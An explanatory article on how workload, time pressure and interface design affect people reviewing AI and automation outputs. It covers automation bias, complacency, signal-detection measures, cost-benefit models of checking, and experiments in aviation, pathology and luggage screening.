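# How interface design and workload affect human review of AI outputs in fast-paced operations

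## What human review is supposed to catch, and how it is measured

In human review of AI outputs, a person accepts, changes or rejects what an algorithm reports or recommends before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist confirms or dismisses a suspected bleed that software has marked on a brain scan, and an air-defence operator confirms or dismisses a computer's classification of a radar track as hostile. Such systems are called decision aids, whether they use AI or simpler automation, and the person who decides what to do with their output is the reviewer. Review is hardest in high-tempo operations such as military targeting, emergency dispatch, acute medicine and security monitoring, where cases arrive faster than a person could fully examine each one and delay can cause harm.

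Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to guard against risks that remain despite technical safeguards. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list what overseers should catch: inaccurate outputs, system failures, malicious manipulation and unfair results. They also distinguish three increasingly demanding standards of success. The lowest is that the person can take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The second is that the person can identify and override individual wrong outputs. The highest is that the person and system together do better than either would alone, which requires the reviewer to accept correct outputs as well as stop wrong ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes. Even a reviewer who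 catches most errors may not improve outcomes if they also reject enough correct outputs.

### One decision from start to finish

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights, half of them with a decision aid that announced events and recommended responses.

In one event on a flight with the aid, the software displays a message in the top left quarter of the screen that a gauge has entered its red zone, with an instruction to press the button for that gauge. The gauge itself, in the lower left quarter, shows a normal reading. The experimenters have told participants that the gauges are always accurate and that the aid is not, so a glance at the gauge is enough to check the message. Meanwhile, the participant is continuously working a joystick to keep two markers aligned and watching a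 map for waypoints to report. Real gauge problems clear after ten seconds if nobody responds, which leaves little time to deliberate. The participant may or may not look at the gauge before pressing its button, pressing a different one, or ignoring the message.

Human review did little to remove the errors the aid introduced. The aid gave participants six wrong directives in 100 events, and they followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter of participants followed all six. The aid also gave no message for six real events, and participants using it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. Participants with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

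The participants were students working for course credit, not pilots, but the set-up made their review easier because accurate contrary evidence was available on the same screen without extra effort.

### Where the terms come from

A commission error is following a wrong directive, as most of Skitka's participants did, and an omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Both terms come from aviation research of the 1990s, but the concern behind them arose earlier, in industrial plants.

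*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines process control, where operators monitor automatic controllers and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers install the controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job well, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task". A computer can make decisions faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the plant uses a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far to trust the operator's judgement of those decisions.

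The argument is strongest where the reviewer has only the aid's own output to go on. It is weaker in Skitka's cockpit, where an accurate gauge sat a few centimetres away. The value of human review depends mainly on whether the reviewer can check the output, meaning compare it with independent evidence before acting on it. Where no such evidence exists, or the reviewer can't reach it in time, the reviewer's approval adds little.

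Aviation researchers studied cases in which crews had the evidence but did not use it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study of an engine fire in which the checklist pointed to the wrong engine. Of the pilots using an automated checklist, 75 per cent shut that engine down, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional one. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) examined the problem as "automation bias", at a time when flight computers were moving from navigation into diagnosing faults and recommending decisions. Later authors quote a 1998 definition by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, which describes omission and commission errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, reviewers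 rely on the output instead of searching for evidence themselves, and make errors when the aid is wrong.

That definition covers two different cases. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when a person never consults the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when the person sees it and sides with the machine anyway. Moving the gauge closer to the message might help someone who never looked, but it does nothing for someone who looked and discounted it. They don't count an error as automation bias if no contrary evidence was available, or if the workload was so unreasonable that nobody could have checked. This restriction matters in fast operations, where it is easy to mistake a shortage of time for bias.

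A related idea is complacency, which means checking an aid less often than its error rate and the stakes call for. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, brought together research on complacency and bias, which researchers had mostly treated separately for years. Complacency is harder to establish than bias because it requires a standard for how much checking would have been enough. A reviewer who checks one output in five may be careless with one aid and sensible with another, and a single missed error is not enough to show which.

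People can rely on automation too much, or neglect it when it would help. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the first misuse and the second disuse, which often follows too many false alarms. They use the term abuse for designers and managers automating functions without regard to what is left for the operator. Lee and See (2004) give examples of misuse and disuse in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

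Algorithm aversion is a more recent name for one form of disuse, the rejection of algorithmic advice that is better than one's own judgement. *Believing or doubting*, an article from the French data protection authority (CNIL), describes 2015 experiments in which participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes turned to human advice instead, even when the human error rate was up to twice as high.

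Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) names four possible results of a review: correct adherence (following a right output), detrimental adherence (following a wrong output), corrective override (rejecting a wrong output), and detrimental override (rejecting a right output). Most measures of review capture only some of these results.

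### What researchers measure

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that many experiments borrow the judge-advisor framework from older research on human advice. A participant gives a first answer, sees the aid's advice, and gives a final answer. For yes-or-no questions, researchers compute a switching rate, which is the share of initial disagreements with the aid in which the person switched to its answer. For numerical estimates, they compute the weight on advice, which is the distance the person moved toward the aid's estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the first answer. A dispatcher who expects an ambulance to take 10 minutes, sees a prediction of 20 and settles on 16 has a weight on advice of 0.6.

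Neither measure needs a correct answer, as *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out for switching. Both can therefore be used where the truth is unknown or disputed, but neither can show whether moving towards the aid was wise. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person, people adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong. A single switching rate would combine a failure to take good advice with a fairly sound resistance to bad advice.

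An experimenter who knows which outputs are wrong can use two more direct measures. The error-detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. Final accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct after review. Either measure can overstate how well someone reviews, because rejecting every output gives a perfect detection rate and accepting every output from an excellent aid gives excellent accuracy.

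None of these numbers shows how the reviewer reached a decision, so researchers also record checking behaviour, such as which files or data fields a person opened, for how long, and (with an eye tracker) where the person looked. These records can help distinguish reviewers who never saw the contrary evidence from those who saw it and gave it no weight. But Bainbridge noticed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, even in control rooms where managers made operators keep a written log to hold their attention. Similarly, opening a window or looking at a gauge is evidence that a reviewer had the opportunity to check, but somewhat weaker evidence that they did.

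Workload is the share of a person's limited attention and working memory that current tasks take up. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, their effort and their frustration. Researchers average the six ratings, sometimes after weighting them by how much each mattered to the task. The score measures how hard the work felt, which doesn't necessarily match how well it went. Skitka used a simpler questionnaire and found that participants with and without the aid reported the same difficulty and effort, though their error patterns differed greatly.

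Trust questionnaires are even cheaper, and were long the main instrument in this field, but they cannot replace measures of behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and explain that trust is a general attitude towards a system, while reliance happens case by case. A person may distrust an aid but have to use it anyway, or trust it with good reason. Skitka's participants estimated the aid's accuracy at about 82 per cent when it was 94, yet they still followed most of its wrong directives.

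People's accounts of what they noticed are no more reliable. Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that pilots explaining their decisions were liable to "remember" cues that had not been there. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports a simulated hiring task with 260 participants. As a group, those who worked with a biased algorithm changed more of its scores than those who worked with an unbiased one, but about 60 per cent of them did not report noticing the bias, so a questionnaire alone would have understated how much they resisted it.

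### Detecting errors and rejecting more

A reviewer who starts to reject more outputs may have become better at spotting errors or just more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it as a framework for human detection of AI errors.

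Signal detection theory assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some correct outputs look odd. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average suspicion of wrong outputs and that of correct ones, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell the two apart. The criterion (c) is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer rejects an output, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A reviewer with a high criterion is reluctant to override the AI.

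Both follow from two proportions. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and F the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose an aid gives 100 yes-or-no outputs, of which 90 are right. The reviewer overrides 6 of the 10 wrong ones and 9 of the 90 right ones. The hit rate H is 0.6 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.1, so sensitivity d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5, and the criterion c is about 0.5. The reviewer has real skill at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but review still lowers the number of correct results from 90 to 87, made up of 81 right outputs kept and 6 wrong ones corrected.

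The same arithmetic, under the theory's usual assumption that both groups of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, gives the results for other reviewers of the same aid:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overridden (of 10) | Right outputs overridden (of 90) | Total overrides | d′ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 6 | 9 | 15 | 1.5 | 87 |
| Overrides at random | 1.5 | 13.5 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
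| Same skill, readier to override (c = 0) | 7.8 | 19.9 | 28 | 1.5 | 78 |
| Same skill, slower to override (c = 1.4) | 2.5 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.5 | 91 |

A higher override rate therefore does not prove that review is better. A skilled reviewer and one who decides by coin toss can both make fifteen overrides, and the most accurate reviewer in the table rarely overrides the AI. Accuracy alone is also a poor guide to skill, since three of these reviewers are equally able but their scores range from 78 to 91. The cognitive science encyclopaedia OECS gives a similar example from a face-recognition test, in which two people with identical sensitivity score 84 and 74 per cent because one is more willing to say that a face is familiar.

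Final accuracy alone is not enough for choosing a reviewer, because it counts every mistake as equally bad. The reviewer who hardly intervenes lets seven or eight of the ten errors through. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best criterion depends on how harmful or beneficial each outcome is. The reviewer in the example stops six wrong outputs but also overrides nine right ones, so the review does more good than harm only if letting a wrong output through is more than one and a half times as harmful as a needless override. If it is about four times as harmful, the best criterion for a person of this sensitivity is 0.5. The ratio is presumably much higher for a missed brain haemorrhage compared with a second look at a healthy scan, whereas in air defence either mistake can kill.

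The criterion can shift in practice without a change in accuracy scores. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in word puzzles. Some had no help, some saw recommendations that were right 70 per cent of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present, with a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people without help, depending on the design. In a forensic search, the same shift would mean more false matches and fewer missed ones, without a change in the accuracy score.

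The signs of these numbers depend on what each study counts as a hit. Benk and Miller count finding a theme that is there. Berger and colleagues count adopting correct advice, so a high criterion in their analysis means a person resists the AI, whereas in the 100-output example it means a person goes along with it. Berger and colleagues' pooled figures of 34 and 20 per cent correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.4 in cases of disagreement, far below the 1.5 in the example.

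Estimates of sensitivity are also less reliable when the reviewer has faced few wrong outputs. A reviewer who catches six out of ten might well catch four or eight of the next ten with no change in skill, so the estimate of d′ could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.1.

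## Why people check or skip checking

Researchers have two main explanations for why reviewers with independent evidence at hand check it in some cases and not in others. One is that reviewers check when the likely benefit seems worth the effort. The other is that their attention drifts away from an aid that has worked well, whether or not they have weighed effort against benefit. The difference matters to designers because making checks easier should help reviewers who skip them to save effort, but may do little for those who look at the evidence without taking it in.

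### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, q the chance that a check reveals the error, L the loss from an uncaught error, t the time a check takes in seconds, and c the value of one second. Checking pays when

p × q × L > c × t

The left side is the average loss that a check avoids, and the right side is the value of the time the check takes. If both are measured in seconds of working time, c is 1. Suppose a check takes 60 seconds and catches four out of five errors (q = 0.8), and an uncaught error takes two hours to fix (L = 7,200). If the aid is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 7,200 = 288 seconds on average, so it is worth doing. If the aid is wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases, a check saves only 28.8 seconds on average, which is less time than it takes. The break-even error rate is just over 1 per cent.

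A reviewer who follows this rule will let some errors through. Over 1,000 cases from the better aid, skipping every check lets through five errors, which lose 36,000 seconds in total. Checking every case would take 60,000 seconds and prevent only 28,800 seconds of that loss, so skipping is the right policy. The result depends heavily on how much each error loses. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, checking is worthwhile once an error loses more than 15,000 seconds, or about four hours. An error that can kill is far worse than that, so a reviewer in targeting or acute medicine who follows the rule would check even very reliable aids, unless time is short.

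The rule also leaves out false alarms. A check can lead a reviewer to reject a correct output, and the resulting loss reduces the gain from checking. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an expected-value analysis in NASA's archive, includes this loss when comparing people with automation at detecting failures. It uses the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the benefits and losses from right and wrong decisions, and how often failures occur.

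Reviewers can also ignore an aid. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) gives conditions for choosing between trusting, verifying and ignoring an AI output. Verifying is better than trusting when the chance that the output is right is below 1 − k/D, where k is the cost of verifying and D is the damage from relying on a wrong output. For a check that catches every error, this condition is the same as the rule above. Verifying is better than ignoring when that chance is above k/V, where V is the value of a correct output.

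Suppose a correct output saves the reviewer five minutes, accepting a wrong one wastes two hours, and a perfect check takes 60 seconds. The reviewer should ignore an aid that is right less than 20 per cent of the time, trust one that is right more than 99.2 per cent of the time, and check anything in between. Slower checks are worthwhile over a narrower range of accuracy. If a check takes more than 288 seconds, the reviewer should either trust the aid or work without it, whatever its accuracy.

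Checks also vary in depth. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models checking as a matter of degree, as *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) explains: a little effort catches the obvious errors, while deeper checks require more expensive steps such as redoing the calculation or consulting an expert. In the running example, suppose that a ten-second glance would reveal half of the errors. The net gain per case, in seconds, is then:

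| Error rate of the aid | Ten-second glance (q = 0.5) | 60-second check (q = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +170 | +228 |
| 1% | +26 | −2 |
| 0.5% | +8 | −31 |
| 0.1% | −6 | −54 |

A glance is therefore still worthwhile when the error rate is too low to justify a full check. A reviewer who glances at nearly everything and examines very little in depth may be using their time well.

The model also separates the worker's interests from the institution's. A reviewer whose manager counts cases per hour, and who never hears about missed errors, has little to lose from missing one, even if it could seriously harm the patient. Skipping the check can then be rational for the reviewer but bad for everyone else.

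### More cases than minutes

So far the rule has treated each case separately, which is only right if the reviewer always has time for another check. At 80 cases an hour, spending 60 seconds checking each one would take 80 minutes, so at least a quarter of the cases must go unchecked even if the reviewer does nothing else.

If the aid is wrong 5 per cent of the time, those 80 cases include four errors on average. A reviewer who fully checks 60 cases would catch an average of 2.4 errors, miss 0.6, and leave one among the 20 unchecked cases. The reviewer could instead spend 45 seconds on each case and cover all 80. This would catch more errors if the shorter check revealed more than 60 per cent of them.

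A reviewer with 80 minutes of checking to do in an hour cannot finish it all, however diligent they are. When checks compete for time in this way, c changes from the ordinary value of a second to the value of the best alternative use of that second, which may be checking a different case. The reviewer should then favour the cases with the highest expected saving per second of checking, which requires some idea of which outputs are likely to be wrong.

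### Do people respond to costs and stakes?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the cost-benefit account in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. In most of the studies, a simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent people achieved alone in pilot tests. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

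When people saw only the AI's suggestion, they had to solve the maze to check it, so larger mazes took more effort to check. As the cost-benefit account predicts, people accepted more wrong suggestions in 25-by-25 mazes than in 10-by-10 ones. The researchers then made checking easier by highlighting the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. This reduced over-reliance in 50-by-50 mazes. It made no clear difference in the smallest mazes, which people could easily solve anyway, or in the medium ones, where the researchers had expected it to help.

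How easily people could use the path also affected how often they accepted wrong suggestions. Written directions ("left, up, right") took more effort to follow, and people who received them accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who received no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

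To test the effect of stakes, the researchers offered 114 people a bonus of either one cent or fifty cents for each large maze they solved correctly. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. At the basic rate of pay, $4 for 20 minutes, people earned one cent in three seconds and fifty cents in 150 seconds. Because the AI was wrong in about a quarter of these mazes, even a perfect check was worth, on average, less than one second's pay at the lower bonus and less than 40 seconds' pay at the higher one. Highlighting the path reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than the higher bonus did, by an estimated 2.47 compared with 0.93 on the scale of the statistical models.

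These results are good evidence that people check more when checking takes less effort or errors matter more, but they don't show that people check the right amount. The participants had no specialist knowledge to draw on and only cents at stake, and the highlighted path always exposed the error, which few explanations of real AI outputs do. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they do not know whether the results extend to high-stakes work.

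People may also act on wrong estimates of how long a task will take. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied 2,691 people and 24 simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or summarising a paragraph. People expected an AI chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, and on the easier tasks it made them about ten seconds slower. They predicted their unaided times well, but they expected tasks to take 43 seconds with AI when they took 86. They spent about 49 of those seconds writing prompts and 38 reading and processing the answers.

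Using the chatbot did not correct the mistake. People who had just completed two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5 per cent of later tasks, while those who had completed two alone chose it for 27.7 per cent. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a companion study of 1,237 people, found that AI did not reduce completion times overall, but that participants rated their effort 0.61 points lower with AI on a seven-point scale. When people in the larger study could choose freely, however, those who used AI reported slightly more mental effort than those who worked alone.

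Both studies examine the decision to use AI, not the decision to check it, so they offer only indirect evidence about review. They suggest that measures of the effort of checking should include mental effort as well as time, and that people underestimate how long it takes to deal with an AI's answer. A reviewer who also underestimates this time might accept a workload that leaves no time for checking.

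### What a reliable aid does to attention

One explanation for skipped checks is divided attention, since reviewers usually have other work to do. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. After a run of correct outputs, reviewers shift their attention to the tasks that seem to need it more.

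Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how reduced checking could reinforce itself. Each correct output raises people's trust in the aid, so they put less effort into checking. Because the aid is usually right, this usually does no harm, which encourages them to check even less. A failure lowers trust much more than a correct output raises it, and leads people to put more effort into checking.

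The early evidence came from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing missed malfunctions than those whose routine had variable reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable.

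Whether this counts as complacency depends on how much checking would have been enough. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets a standard by assigning a cost to each pattern of looking and calculating the best one, which is the same however reliable the automation is. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation had the more costly monitoring pattern, but that it became more efficient over time. That improvement is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. However, this conclusion depends on the model's costs, and under the simple rule above, people would look less often as errors become rarer.

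Manzey and colleagues had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on and an aid diagnosed the fault. The readings needed to check its diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, so the computer logged every check. Each click showed one reading for ten seconds. The students also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random. The researchers had warned them that the aid was imperfect and told them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

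In the first experiment, 42 students worked with the aid and 14 without it. Students with the aid seemed to save effort sensibly in much of their checking. Over time, they opened fewer of the readings that were merely useful but still opened about 93.5 per cent of the necessary ones. They checked less completely when checking took more work, completing 97.6 per cent of the necessary steps for faults they could verify with two readings, compared with 91.1 per cent for faults that also required them to adjust the system and watch the result. The drop was largest among students whose aid would make the repair for them once they confirmed the diagnosis.

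After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students followed it, while 13 of the 14 students without the aid identified the fault correctly. Only seven of those 18 students had skipped part of the check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid.

The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, but those who missed it did not. Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign that some students had looked at the readings without taking them in. The timing alone doesn't prove this, because the students who caught the error may have slowed down only after noticing something was wrong.

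The second experiment, with 88 students, tested this explanation by stopping the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asking what they had seen. Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings.

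These numbers are small, but they suggest that weak and strong automation bias do not cover every case, because some people open the contrary evidence and still don't register it.

### Telling economy from bias

Some of the evidence fits both the attentional account and the expected-value rule. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants monitored well when they had no other task. Both accounts predict this, the expected-value rule because people with nothing else to do lose almost nothing by monitoring. Less complete checking of complicated faults also fits both.

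Skipping a check is stronger evidence of bias when the check takes almost no time. Skitka's participants thought their aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, and they could check its messages by glancing at a gauge. At that rate, if a glance took one second and always revealed an error, checking was worthwhile for anyone willing to spend about six seconds to avoid a mistake. Yet participants followed most of the wrong directives. Saving time could explain some of this, because the joystick task made each second more valuable and students working for course credit may not have cared much about errors. It is a poor explanation for professionals who skip an equally quick check when lives are at stake.

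Reviewers also need to know the error rate before they can sensibly decide to check less, and a short run of good results is weak evidence that the rate is low. An aid that is wrong 14 per cent of the time will still produce 20 correct outputs in a row about once in 20 attempts. For an aid at the example's break-even rate of about 1 per cent, a flawless run would have to reach nearly 290 outputs to be equally unlikely. Those outputs count as evidence only if someone checked them or later learned whether they were right. A reviewer who stops checking after a good first hour has too little evidence to justify stopping and loses the chance to collect more. Skipping checks is much easier to defend when an organisation has measured the aid's error rate on similar cases and told its reviewers the result.

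Looking at information without taking it in is the hardest behaviour to explain as a way of saving effort, because the reviewer has already spent the time. If inattention reduces q from 0.8 to 0.15, a 60-second check is no longer worthwhile even at an error rate of 5 per cent. The behaviour could still fit the cost-benefit account, since attention takes effort and the students may have saved it where nobody could see, while still clicking as instructed. But that saving makes little sense when careful reading would add only a few seconds to a check already under way.

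The effect of an earlier failure also suggests that attention matters. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 followed a wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Among students who had not seen an earlier failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20.

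Checking more after a failure is reasonable, since the failure is evidence that the aid makes mistakes. Among students who worked through the longer session, those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others. That difference seems too small to explain the whole fall in errors. The early failure probably also made students read more carefully, which would barely show in a log of what they opened.

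## Time pressure and competing tasks

A reviewer may have a deadline on the current case, other tasks competing for attention, or a hard case. These pressures interfere with checking in different ways, though researchers often group them as workload. In the rule p × q × L > c × t, a deadline caps t, the time the reviewer can spend on a check. If a check needs 60 seconds and the reviewer has only 20, they cover less of the evidence, so q, the chance of finding an error, falls. Competing tasks raise c, because every second of checking delays another task. A hard case raises the t needed to reach the same q.

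A deadline mainly reduces search time. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had people search X-ray images by uncovering them piece by piece with a mouse. Under high time pressure, people uncovered less of the images that contained no target, even though they could only rule out a target by searching the whole image.

Competing tasks take away attention, as they did in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight-simulator experiment. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators may also stop tracking how often an aid is right and fall back on an earlier impression of it. This is still a hypothesis, because the participants in that study had only one task, classifying vessels.

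Difficult cases can overload working memory. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which people monitored a system for dangerous readings. One display showed raw numbers, so people had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading. They did worse with it than with a display that showed gauges with the danger zones marked. Display designers can remove this kind of difficulty, but not the difficulty of an ambiguous scan.

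### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of a deadline on 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, a figure laboratories use to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. They estimated each image first without AI, then again two weeks later with an AI prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

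Participants' mean weight on advice was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). This shift is small. If a pathologist's own estimate is 20 per cent and the AI predicts 40 per cent, the countdown would move the pathologist's final estimate from 29.6 to 30.8 per cent, adding 1.2 percentage points to the error if the AI is wrong.

Such a small change rarely alters what happens to the patient. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so the change matters only if it moves the estimate across that threshold. For the pathologist who starts at 20 per cent, the countdown does this only if the AI's prediction lies between about 29.3 and 30.4 per cent.

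Rosbach and colleagues counted harmful reversals, in which a participant's estimate was on the correct side of the threshold without AI but on the wrong side with a wrong AI prediction. There were 19 in 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, which they interpret as more severe automation bias. But the estimates varied so widely that the difference is only about 1.35 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

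The measure of reliance also ignores whether people move toward or away from the AI's prediction, so someone who first says 30, sees a prediction of 40 and then says 20 still scores 0.33. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which could raise the score even if hurrying didn't increase the AI's influence. However, a regression that accounts for direction showed a similar rise, with the weight of the AI's prediction going from 0.41 to 0.48. A control group that estimated the images twice without AI would have shown how many of the moves away from the AI were just normal variation in people's estimates.

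The countdown reduced accuracy at least as clearly for people working alone as for people using the AI. Average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points without the AI and from 11.7 to 12.2 points with it. The AI may have reduced the effect of the deadline, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant (p = 0.46).

Participants reported about the same confidence when they were rushed. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group that appears to use the same 560 AI-assisted estimates, reports average confidence of 3.63 out of 5 with the countdown and 3.65 without it. A supervisor could not have relied on reviewers' reported confidence to tell when they were going too fast.

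### When extra reliance helps

Relying more on an aid under time pressure is harmful only if the aid is worse than the judgement it replaces. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) showed this in a simulated task in which people searched drone images for targets with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. According to *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, Rice and Keller also reported in 2009 that people under time pressure complied more with a diagnostic aid.

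A simple model shows what extra reliance can and can't do. Suppose a reviewer follows the aid in some share of cases, uses their own judgement in the rest, and cannot tell which outputs are wrong. With plenty of time, the reviewer's own judgement is right 85 per cent of the time, and they follow the aid in 30 per cent of cases. Under a deadline, their accuracy falls to 70 per cent and they follow the aid in 60 per cent of cases. The results for a good aid and a poor one are:

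| Accuracy of the aid | With plenty of time | Under a deadline, same reliance | Under a deadline, more reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 77.5% | 85% |
| 60% | 77.5% | 67% | 64% |

With the better aid, the extra reliance makes up for most of the accuracy lost to the deadline, but the reviewer is still less accurate than without a deadline. To exceed that earlier accuracy, they would have to follow the aid in more than 72 per cent of cases. So a deadline can make people use a good aid more sensibly and still make their final decisions worse.

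Rieger and Manzey (2022) found no overall benefit from time pressure in two experiments on luggage screening. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Some worked alone, some with a highly reliable aid and some with a less reliable one. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, the shorter time harmed performance whether or not people had an aid. When the advice came after the inspection, the shorter time harmed only those working alone. In both experiments, people and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

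These results conflict with those of Rice and colleagues on whether pressure can improve performance, but both sets of results fit the model. Pressure helps only if people start to follow a good aid often enough to make up for their own lost accuracy. Rice and colleagues' participants evidently did so with the reliable aid. Rieger and Manzey's participants kept overruling an aid that was better than they were, even with only a few seconds to look.

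People may also use an aid more often without checking it less. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions in a simulated strike-planning task, and changed the time requirements towards the end. Participants used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. A log of requests to the software would have shown growing dependence, but not whether participants examined its suggestions less.

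### Which answer stands when time runs out

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) varied how long people had before and after they saw an AI's suggestion. People followed the AI more when they had longer to make their final decision, which seems to contradict the finding that hurried people rely on AI more. The effect of having longer to look at the case beforehand depended on the task.

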